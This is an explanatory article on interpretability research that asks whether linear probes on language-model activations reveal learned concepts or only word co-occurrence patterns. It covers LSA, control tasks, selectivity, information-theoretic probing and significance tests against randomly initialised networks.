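# Testing whether neural networks learn concepts or only correlations that simpler methods also find

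## What it means to say a network has a concept, and the simpler explanations

Interpretability research studies the numbers inside a neural network to work out what the network has learned. Many papers report that a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, "represents" a concept such as place, time, emotion, truth, or the grammatical role of a word. The usual evidence is that researchers can predict the concept from the model's internal numbers. But for some of these findings, a far simpler method scores nearly as well. It can be enough to count which words appear near each other or, in some experiments, to use an untrained network. How much this weakens the original claim depends partly on the size of the scores and partly on what one thinks a concept is.

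In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of about 40,000 places through Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta. They then fitted a linear regression from the model's internal numbers for each name to the place's latitude and longitude. On places left out of the fitting, the regression accounted for about 91% of the variation in location. Because Llama-2 had trained only on text, Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that such models learn more than superficial statistics.

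A high score on the regression could mean that the model has learned where cities are, or only which country each city belongs to. Text about Lyon tends to mention France, and text about Osaka tends to mention Japan. A model that had learned only these associations would already contain most of the information the regression needs, because cities in one country are usually close together compared with the distances between countries.

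### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, which is a vector of numbers (8,192 in Llama-2-70b) that depends on the token and the text before it.

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations, while leaving the model itself alone. For the map, Gurnee and Tegmark stacked the activations into a matrix $A$ with one row per place, put the true coordinates into a matrix $Y$, and chose the weights $W$ that minimise

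$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2.$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns in its training data. Multiplying a new place's activation by $W$ then gives that place's predicted location.

The common score for numerical properties, such as latitude, is $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no properties, the common score is AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

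Probes need labels for the property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often interpret each unit of that dictionary, called a latent, as one feature or concept.

Neither tool shows whether the model uses what the researcher has found. To test that, researchers intervene by changing an activation while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. Steering adds a direction to the activation, ablation removes one, and patching copies in all or part of an activation from a run on a different input.

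### How far word counts go

Word counts compare better with a 70-billion-parameter network than one might expect, as latent semantic analysis (LSA) made clear. Dumais's *Latent Semantic Analysis* traces the method to papers from 1988 and 1990 on information retrieval, a field whose systems mostly looked for documents containing the query's own words.

LSA starts from a table of counts. Here is a tiny one with invented numbers, showing how often four city names appear near four other words:

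| | Rhône | Provence | yen | shrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marseille | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Osaka | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Kyoto | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each row is a vector for its city. The standard measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which for these counts runs from 0 (no column where both cities have a nonzero count) to 1 (counts in the same proportions). The cosine is 0.8 for Lyon and Marseille and 0 for Lyon and Osaka.

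With real text, the next step is to reweight the counts so that very frequent words and words spread evenly over all documents matter less. This step isn't needed for the toy table. Singular value decomposition then rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The strengths here are 3, 3, 1 and 1. The two strong patterns are "French city with French context word" and its Japanese counterpart. The weak patterns distinguish Lyon from Marseille and Osaka from Kyoto.

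The last step of LSA is to keep the strong patterns and discard the weak ones. If we keep two, the rows for Lyon and Marseille both become [1.5, 1.5, 0, 0], and those for Osaka and Kyoto both become [0, 0, 1.5, 1.5]. The cosine between Lyon and Marseille rises from 0.8 to 1. The rows still separate the two countries but no longer distinguish cities in the same country.

A latitude probe fitted to these compressed vectors can do no better than predict about 44.5 degrees north for both French cities and 34.9 for both Japanese ones. On these four cities that gives an $R^2$ of about 0.97, even though the vectors don't distinguish Lyon from Marseille. The example shows that a probe can reach a high $R^2$ with little geographic information, though it proves nothing about Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark warned that if the model had one direction per country, a probe could learn each country's latitude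 from the labels and place every city at its country's centre.

Discarding information looks like a defect in the toy example, but it makes LSA much more effective at scale. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, applied LSA to 30,473 encyclopedia passages containing 60,768 distinct words, and kept about 300 dimensions. They then tested it on 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, where it chose whichever of the four options had the highest cosine with the target word. It got 64.4% right, while applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. Corrected for guessing, LSA scored 52.5% with the compression and 16% without it. Compressing many thousands of words into a few hundred dimensions moves words closer together if they appear in similar contexts, even if they rarely or never occur together. For example,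 "gears" and "brakes" may seldom share a passage, but both appear with "cars".

LSA gives each word a single vector that is the same in every sentence, which people now call a static word embedding. In Landauer and Dumais's encyclopedia space, "fly" has a cosine of 0.69 with "insect" and 0.02 with "ball", even when the sentence is about baseball. A language model's activation for "fly" changes with the sentence.

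Among static embeddings, researchers today most often use word2vec and GloVe as baselines. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) explains how each produces its vectors. In one common version of word2vec, a small network averages the vectors of the words around a gap to predict the missing word, and training adjusts the vectors whenever the prediction is wrong. GloVe compresses a table of how often words occur together into vectors.

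These procedures look different, but they draw on much the same information. A useful way to express that information is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a context word $c$ occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2 \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}.$$

In the toy table, Lyon and Rhône each account for 3 of the 12 counts, so if they were independent, the pair would account for 1/16 of the total. It actually accounts for 2/12, about 2.7 times as much, which gives a PMI of about 1.4. For Lyon and Provence, the PMI is only 0.4. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) traces the development from LSA's word-document tables to later methods that factor PMI tables. It also cites earlier work by Levy and Goldberg and the GloVe paper, which found that embeddings trained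 by prediction and embeddings built from counts both reflect the corpus's co-occurrence statistics.

### Three ways to get a high score without a concept

A probe score means little without something to compare it with. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high. The answer depends on which simpler explanation one wants to rule out, and three matter most.

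The property may already be present in word co-occurrence, as country is in the toy table. The control is to train the same kind of probe on LSA, word2vec or GloVe vectors. For properties of whole texts rather than single words, the usual control is a surface baseline, a classifier that uses only which words a text contains. This is typically logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which are higher for words that are frequent in the text and lower for words that are common across all texts. If the baseline scores as well as the probe on the network, the probe's score is no evidence that the network learned more than which words occur together.

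Another possibility is that the probe learned the task and the network didn't. A probe that receives thousands of numbers per example has a lot of room to memorise, and it can learn structure from the labels that the network never had, as when a probe learns each country's latitude. Researchers test for memorising with a control task that gives each word type a fixed random label, so a probe can succeed only by remembering the labels. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. Holding out whole groups is a better test for structure that came from the labels. For example, researchers can train the probe on some continents and test it on one left out of training.

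A probe may also succeed because of the network's architecture rather than anything the network learned. Even an untrained network gives different words different vectors and mixes each word with its neighbours, so much of the input's structure survives in scrambled form, and a probe with enough labelled examples can recover some of it. For example, a probe that predicts where places are might do fairly well just by picking up that names beginning with "San" cluster in some parts of the world and names ending in "-grad" in others. The control for this is to run the probe on a randomised model, which has the same architecture but with some or all of its trained weights replaced by random ones. Belinkov reports that several groups found a significant amount of decodable information in such random features.

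Passing one of these tests does not rule out the explanations that the others address. A randomised model has never seen any text, so a trained model can easily beat it just by recording which names occur near "France". Similarly, a probe on GloVe vectors, which are built from co-occurrence counts, can be highly selective, meaning that it does much better on the real task than on random labels. Random-label and random-weight controls therefore do not test whether word statistics explain a result, which is probably the first objection most readers would raise.

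### Rival standards for having a concept

Even if a result survives all three controls, whether the network "has the concept" depends on how strictly one defines having a concept, and people in this debate use quite different definitions.

The least demanding standard is decodability: a probe can predict the property from the activations on new examples. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) argues that this can't be enough, even when the probe separates the classes perfectly. Let $T$ and $N$ be properties equal to 0 or 1, where $T$ is the property of interest and $N$ tends to occur with it. The scores $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + 0.5N$ both have an AUC of 1, because $s_2$ gives every negative example 0 or 0.5 and every positive one 1 or 1.5, and so still ranks all positives above all negatives. But $s_2$ changes when $N$ changes and $T$ does not.

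Real probes do this too. Klein trained many probes to detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service, using training data in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. On one 7-billion-parameter model, changing only a review's opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. This range covers the probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best. When opinions of food and service were no longer correlated in the training data, the net shift among near-best probes fell to between 2% and 28%. Most of the confusion therefore came from the probes' training data, and their accuracy did not reveal it.

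A stricter standard requires a network to recognize the same thing across different wordings. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, hold that a model has a basic kind of conceptual understanding when a single internal feature unites the different ways a thing can appear. Their main example is an SAE latent that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages, and in pictures. Its strongest activations occur only for that bridge, and amplifying it made the model mention the bridge in answer to unrelated questions. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still debate whether SAEs find a model's real features.

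An older result also gives reason for caution about invariance. *Learning Human-like Knowledge by Singular Value Decomposition* (Landauer, Laham and Foltz, 1997) reported that LSA, after training on paragraphs paired with their translations, retrieved documents at least as well when the query was in another language as when it was in the same one. If matching across languages were sufficient for having a concept, LSA would have concepts too, even though it is only a compressed table of word counts. Some people accept that conclusion, as discussed below.

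Others emphasise generalisation to new kinds of cases. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that any finite record of how people have used a word fits more than one rule for using it next. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies this to language models, arguing that a model can hold useful regularities and do expert work on familiar material, yet lack the abstraction needed to carry those regularities into a new domain. By this standard, a probe for truth that works on statements about cities should also work on statements about chemistry. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), a probe for whether language is coherent worked on held-out groups of examples, while baselines given only the words stayed near chance. The paper still leaves open whether the structure it found amounts to a concept, pending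 evidence that the structure extends to new rule systems, holds up across domains and models, and plays a causal part in the model's judgments.

Philosophers of mind tend to care about causal use. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions: an internal state must carry information about a feature, and the system must use that information to produce its behaviour. They give the example of grammatical number. If a probe can predict from a model's activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the activations meet the first condition. If researchers then erase only the number information and the model starts producing verbs that disagree with their subjects, that is evidence that the model was using it.

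Millière and Buckner add that a real representation must be able to be wrong, a requirement that interpretability papers seldom discuss. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe finds "plural" in the activation, and shifting the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. They think a full account also needs a theory of what the activation is supposed to track, which experiments alone don't provide.

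Interventions also have problems. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that steering may affect several features at once or work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A null result can mislead too, because a model may hold the same information in more than one place, so that erasing one copy changes nothing. Gurnee and Tegmark say that their probe results alone do not show that Llama-2 uses the coordinates.

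Under a fairly demanding working standard, an internal state is a semantic abstraction if it tracks a property across different wordings, extends to new kinds of cases, and plays a part in what the model does. Decoding the property from the state is then the first step in testing whether it meets this standard.

### Whether co-occurrence is already a kind of meaning

A respectable tradition rejects the contrast drawn so far between concepts and co-occurrence. The linguists J. R. Firth and Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s that words used in similar ways have similar meanings, an idea now known as the distributional hypothesis. Arseniev-Koehler distinguishes a weak reading of it, in which patterns of use correlate with meaning, from a strong reading, in which they are the meaning. Under the strong reading, it makes little sense to say that a network learned a word's distribution but not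 its meaning.

Landauer and Dumais also gave two readings of their results. The conservative reading is that much of what a vocabulary test demands can be recovered from the contexts in which words occur. The radical one treats LSA's mechanism as a possible theory of how people acquire all knowledge. They rejected the objection that LSA is only "a sort of statistical mirage" that reflects meaning without containing any. They argued that people learn most words from other words, and rarely by having someone point at the object. Many well-read adults, for example, know that Buddha sat under a banyan tree but have no idea what a banyan is. They estimated that about three quarters of LSA's knowledge of a word came from passages that did not contain it.

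The conservative reading is hard to dispute. A synonym test is weak evidence for the radical one, and LSA's failures count against it. Landauer and colleagues found that antonyms were about as close in the LSA space (average cosine 0.18) as synonyms (0.17), with unrelated pairs at 0.01. LSA also ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector, and it cannot represent causal or logical relations. Someone who believes that meaning is use can accept all of this, because sharing a passage is only a small part of how people use words, and a language model trained on ordered text has access to much more.

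Critics of the usage view have a more basic objection, which Millière and Buckner trace to Stevan Harnad. He compared learning meaning from text to learning a language from a dictionary written in that same language, where definitions lead only to more symbols and never to the things the symbols refer to. Defenders such as Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that a concept like "justice" gets its content from its relations to other concepts, and that text is full of evidence about those relations. Whether the statistics of next-word prediction amount to relations of the right kind remains unresolved.

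Mathematical analysis also suggests that ordinary training does something like LSA, which is a reason not to draw the line too sharply. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that next-word training pushes a model's vectors towards the singular value decomposition of a table recording which words can follow which contexts. In their small example, built from sentences about organisms, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals and the next separates mammals from other animals. The analysis assumes a model flexible enough to give each context any vector, so it describes a tendency, not everything a real transformer (the standard design for language models) computes.

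The baselines are useful whichever side is right. Suppose LSA vectors predicted latitude as well as Llama-2's activations do. Someone who believes that meaning is use could say that Llama-2 has a concept of location, but would have to say the same of the LSA vectors. A sceptic would deny that either has the concept. They could still agree that the probe had found nothing that took a large neural network to learn, because that conclusion doesn't depend on a theory of meaning.

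Simple counts may not capture some distinctions. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, looked at sentences such as "tigers are striped" and "cars have radios". Both are generally true, but people see stripes as part of being a tiger, whereas radios just happen to be common in cars. Some theorists have argued that nobody could learn this difference from experience. All the language models that Hu and colleagues tested were sensitive to how common a property is. When the comparison held that constant, the models before GPT-4 struggled with the distinction, but GPT-4 succeeded. This is evidence that a language model can learn the distinction, and that a model can track how common a property is without learning the distinction.

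## Grammar probes tested with random labels and random networks

Much of the argument about what probe scores mean began with grammar. In the late 2010s, several research groups trained probes on sentence encoders, which are networks that give each word in a sentence a vector that depends on the other words. Two of the best-known encoders were ELMo, which reads a sentence in both directions with recurrent layers, and BERT, an early transformer from Google. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer finds the right part of speech for 97.2% of the words in a standard collection of newspaper sentences. High scores like this looked like evidence that the encoders had learned grammar from raw text.

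The 97.2% is only about seven points higher than the score from giving every word its most common tag, regardless of context. That simple method already gets about 90% right because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech.

### Untrained encoders

An early challenge came from *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018), which compared encoders trained on language modelling, translation and other tasks with an untrained encoder with random weights. All were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carry information forward. Zhang and Bowman froze each encoder and trained a classifier to predict grammatical labels from its activations. The labels were either parts of speech or supertags, a much finer set of 1,327 labels that record how a word combines with its neighbours, such as whether a verb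 takes an object.

The table shows the percent accuracy of each encoder's best recurrent layer and of a rule that always chooses a word's most common tag.

| Task and amount of labelled data | Most common tag | Untrained encoder | Best trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all data | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Parts of speech, 1% of data | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all data | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
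| Supertags, 1% of data | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the labelled data, roughly 40,000 sentences, a random network's lead over the most-common-tag rule is more than half that of the best trained encoder. With about 400 sentences, the random network no longer beats the rule, while the best trained encoder loses only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the classifier was identifying nearby words and memorising which combinations go with which tags. To check, they trained classifiers to use a single activation to name a word a few positions away. These classifiers did better with the untrained encoder than with any trained one. The trained encoders therefore held less readable information about nearby words, yet they were better for tagging. This is good evidence that their lead over the untrained encoder came from something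 other than memorised neighbours. It gives little information about what produced the larger part of the score, which the untrained encoder also reached.

Earlier work had found parts of speech easier to read from the first layer of translation models than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in their untrained encoder, so it may come from the architecture rather than from training on translation.

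### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks and selectivity to measure memorising directly. For parts of speech, the procedure goes like this:

1. List every word type in the corpus, meaning every distinct word, however often it occurs.
2. Pick one of the 45 tags at random for each type, giving common tags a higher chance.
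3. Relabel every occurrence of the word with its random tag, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
5. Subtract its accuracy on new sentences from the accuracy of the probe for the real tags. The result is the selectivity.

Here is what the labels might look like for two short phrases, "they run home" and "a long run":

| Word | they | run | home | a | long | run |
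|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | verb | adverb | determiner | adjective | noun |
| Random tag | number | preposition | verb | noun | noun | preposition |

The two occurrences of "run" have different real tags, so a probe needs context to get both right. They share a random tag that has nothing to do with grammar. The probe can predict that tag only by recognising "run" in the activation and remembering that "run" goes with "preposition". For a word that never came up in training, it can only guess the random tag.

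On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's 97.3% is weak evidence that the layer encodes grammar, because the MLP did almost as well on labels with no grammar in them. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and units during training and was the usual way to restrain such probes, did not improve selectivity.

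The results for syntax were less clear. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically (in "dogs bark", the head of "dogs" is "bark"). The control task randomly assigned each word type a fixed head, either the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. A bilinear probe, the nearest thing to a linear one here, found 89.0% of the real heads, with a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP found 92.3% but did even better on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang thought the MLP's extra accuracy might be real, because a simple probe may not be able to extract some information about sentence structure, but selectivity alone can't show whether it is.

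They then used selectivity to compare layers. Several papers had concluded from slightly higher accuracy that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second. Hewitt and Liang probed both, along with a baseline that replaced ELMo's recurrent layers with an untrained one. These are the results for linear probes:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
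| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained recurrent layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on a random layer. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity, which the probe on the random layer can easily read and use. Word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so a probe that scores 96.6% there must be using something else, presumably a representation of part of speech.

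This is plausible, but nearly all the differences in selectivity come from accuracy on the random tags. Word identity is easier to read from layer 1, but that doesn't establish that the probe for real tags used it. The untrained layer also received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so it was only partly random. The three layers differ more clearly when the probe has to find each word's head. In this comparison, the bilinear probe found 89.7% of heads from layer 1, 84.5% from layer 2 and 79.9% from the untrained layer. Choosing a head depends on the whole sentence, so it makes sense that training the encoder would help more with this task.

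Random labels and random weights don't address another shortcut, which is guessing the grammar of a sentence from the meaning of its words. In "the cat chased the mouse", anyone who knows about cats and mice can guess which noun is the subject without parsing the sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested syntax probes on sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", with made-up words in place of meaningful ones. The grammar of a sentence like "the blorps snerfed the wug" is still clear from its word order, its endings and the word "the". The probes had been trained on representations of normal sentences from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and they did worse on the nonsense sentences in every case. One kind of probe lost 15.4 points on average. In most cases the probes still beat the baselines, though by much less. Part of the drop may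 be because invented words are also unusual input for the language model, but it seems likely that the probes' scores on normal sentences partly reflected meaning rather than syntax.

### Objections to control tasks

The most thorough attack on selectivity came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that if probing is supposed to measure how much an activation $R$ reveals about a label $T$, then the right quantity is the mutual information:

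$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's average loss (its cross-entropy) is never below it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. Choosing a weaker probe because it memorises poorly only makes the estimate worse.

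Pimentel and colleagues also questioned whether memorising is a problem. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. They found it odd to select probes for being bad at this, because people also memorise words.

Pimentel and colleagues recognized an awkward consequence of their argument: if probing measures mutual information, it can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, or either from the text itself. BERT almost certainly gives any two different sentences different activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. The activations must then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same holds for a random network that keeps different sentences apart. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should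 work out how to measure ease of extraction instead. They thereby conceded a good deal to Hewitt and Liang, whose preference for simple probes was partly about ease.

Pimentel and colleagues replaced random labels with a comparison to fastText, a static word embedding. They measured how many more bits of information a strong probe could get from multilingual BERT than from fastText. On parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In English, the initial uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits, of which fastText left 0.39 and BERT left 0.23. BERT did better in every language at naming the grammatical relation between a word and its head, which depends more on context. The largest gain was in English, where BERT left 0.45 of 4.48 bits and fastText left 1.00.

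Pimentel and colleagues describe this as at most 12% more information than a simple baseline. That is fair, but the 12% is a share of all the uncertainty, most of which the words alone remove. BERT also removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained after fastText. For parts of speech, the estimates for six languages show BERT containing less information than a static vector for the same word, by up to 4.2% in Turkish, which is impossible under Pimentel and colleagues' own theory. Those negative numbers come from imperfect probes and limited data. *Bird's Eye* (2021), another paper on information-theoretic probing, notes that mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions.

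Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure of ease in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Imagine sending somebody the labels for a set of words when they already have the activations. You send the first block of labels without help, which costs $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits, per label if there are 45 tags. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.15 bits. You retrain on everything sent so far, send the next block, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and $n_1$ labels in the first block, the total is

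$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i \geq 1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from a probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. If a probe learns quickly from the activations, $L$ is small. If it eventually reaches the same accuracy by memorising thousands of cases, $L$ is large, because the early blocks cost so much.

Description length is a good way to make sense of Zhang and Bowman's results. Their random encoder needed somewhere between 400 and 4,000 labelled sentences before it beat the most-common-tag rule on parts of speech. A description length would reflect this need for data, which can't be seen in a score that uses all the data.

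Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tried to do without a separate probe. They gave GPT-2 a sentence and one of its words and had it produce the label as the next token. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of up to 200 vectors placed before the sentence. Prompting labelled parts of speech with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for an MLP probe. When GPT-2 had random weights, prompting scored 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP probe still scored 47.9%. They took this to mean that prompting learns very little by itself, so its high score on the pretrained model must come from the model.

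The control task led to the opposite conclusion, because prompting had the worst selectivity of the three methods. With random tags, it scored 74.5% on the trained GPT-2, so its selectivity was 19.8, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for a linear probe. To find out why, Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the random GPT-2. The MLP's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and prompting's fell to 7.7%. A control task is supposed to measure only the probe's ability to memorise, but accuracy clearly depends heavily on the activations too, because word identity is easier to read from some networks than from others.

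This weakens selectivity as a way to compare probes. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent as long as the control is random. That result doesn't seem to extend to randomising the whole network, since a different method came out best under each of Li and colleagues' two controls. Prompting's low score on random weights also isn't entirely evidence in its favour. A prefix can only work through the layers that follow it, so randomising those layers may break the method whether or not the information survives.

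A control task may not make sense in some settings. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word. No word in their test set had appeared in training, so a probe couldn't look up the answers for test words and would have no basis for predicting random labels. They argue that such a split already serves the purpose of a control task.

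They are right about lookup, but a probe could still learn from words that resemble each other. "Session" might be in the training set and "sessions" in the test set. The probe is also applied at the last token, which many words share. If that token predicts a word's letter count fairly well, the probe can succeed even if the model hasn't worked out the spelling. Splitting the data by tokens, as Datta and colleagues did in one of their settings, reduces this problem. Running the same probe on a randomised model would be another check.

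### A significance test against random networks

Comparing a trained network with one or two random ones doesn't show how much random networks vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability methods, from probes to the heat maps that explain image classifiers, also produce findings from networks that have learned nothing.

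The test works with any method that produces a score. Run the method on the trained network and call the result $T_{\text{obs}}$. Make $B$ copies of the network, give each new random weights, and run the whole method on each, including training a new probe, to get $T_1, \ldots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}.$$

If the trained network were just another random one, its score would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all $B+1$ networks, so its chance of coming first would be $1/(B+1)$. The formula therefore counts the trained network itself, with the 1 in the numerator, and $\hat{p}$ can never reach zero. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, however large the trained network's lead. With 20, it is about 0.048.

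This matters when a study tests many layers. For 12 layers, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0042. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 239 random networks. Once the trained network outscores all the random ones, the p-value does not show how large the effect is, so the paper also reports effect sizes.

It applies the test to three tasks, each time with 100 random networks.

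The first experiment trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, using BERT's activations averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random BERTs, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend.

The part-of-speech probes used 500 sentences from a news corpus. BERT's layers looked very good compared with always guessing the most common tag. Only the middle layers were significantly better than random BERTs, and their lead was much smaller.

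The last experiment repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's map of place names on Pythia-160m, a model several hundred times smaller than their Llama-2-70b. This time the random networks kept Pythia's trained token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and only the layers above were random. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end, while Pythia's own layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, Pythia's score was ahead by about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. So Pythia's layers add something to the map, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings. The embeddings are also trained, so this comparison measures only what the layers add, not everything the model learned.

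The test measures how much more a probe can get from the trained network than from a random one, so BERT can fail it on sentiment and still have information about sentiment. Words like "dreadful" and "superb" reveal a lot about a sentence's sentiment, and a random network still gives each word its own vector. Averaging those vectors over a sentence produces something like a scrambled list of its words, from which a probe can learn which words are positive. The trained and the random network may both contain the information, in which case BERT fails the test because the baseline is high. According to the paper, the layers that fail the test on parts of speech also still have the information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

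A failed test may also reflect the amount of data. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, the gap between trained and untrained encoders grew much wider when the classifier was given fewer labels, so a result at one sample size may not hold at another. With few test sentences, the scores are also noisy, which makes a small real advantage easy to miss.

The choice of random network matters as well. Researchers can randomise all the weights, randomise only one layer, or use a checkpoint from early in training. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference to the score. If the embeddings are kept, the comparison tests whether the later layers made a difference. The paper recommends that researchers report which version they used, which seems a minimum because a finding can pass one version and fail another.

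### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A model might make no use of a property even if a probe for it beats the random networks, has high selectivity and works on nonsense sentences. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) found evidence of this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models on a reasoning task using data in which properties such as verb tense didn't help, and probes could still decode those properties well above chance.

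In the letter-counting study, Datta and colleagues asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to count letters, with answers of 1, 2 or 3. The models' accuracy was close to the 33% of random guessing, but linear probes could still recover the counts from early and middle layers. Datta and colleagues traced part of the failure to components in the last layers that lowered the probability of the correct answer.

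A probe's selectivity and the model's own grammatical behavior can also improve at different points in training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, through 19 checkpoints. They trained probes for 12 properties, including parts of speech, grammatical relations and the types of named entities, and used selectivity to measure how decodable each one was. They also tested a probe that predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. In the smaller model, this probe's selectivity rose fastest around step 297 of training, while the model's own preference for correct verbs improved fastest around step 1,414.

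A simple baseline also does well on the verb test. Wang and colleagues chose sentences with misleading nouns between the subject and the verb, as in "the key to the cabinets". A classifier that saw only the last token before the verb was still right 84.7% of the time, compared with about 93% for the probe.

Their main interest was in when training puts pressure on a property. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation is the direction in which a small change would affect the model's next-word prediction most. Wang and colleagues measured what share $\pi$ of the squared length of these gradients fell within the $k$ directions that the probe used, out of $d$ in total. A random choice of $k$ directions would capture $k/d$ on average, so they computed

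$$\log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

for the real probe and subtracted the same quantity for the control probe. They call the difference Concept Energy. If it is positive, the model's predictions are more sensitive to the directions for the real property than to those for random labels.

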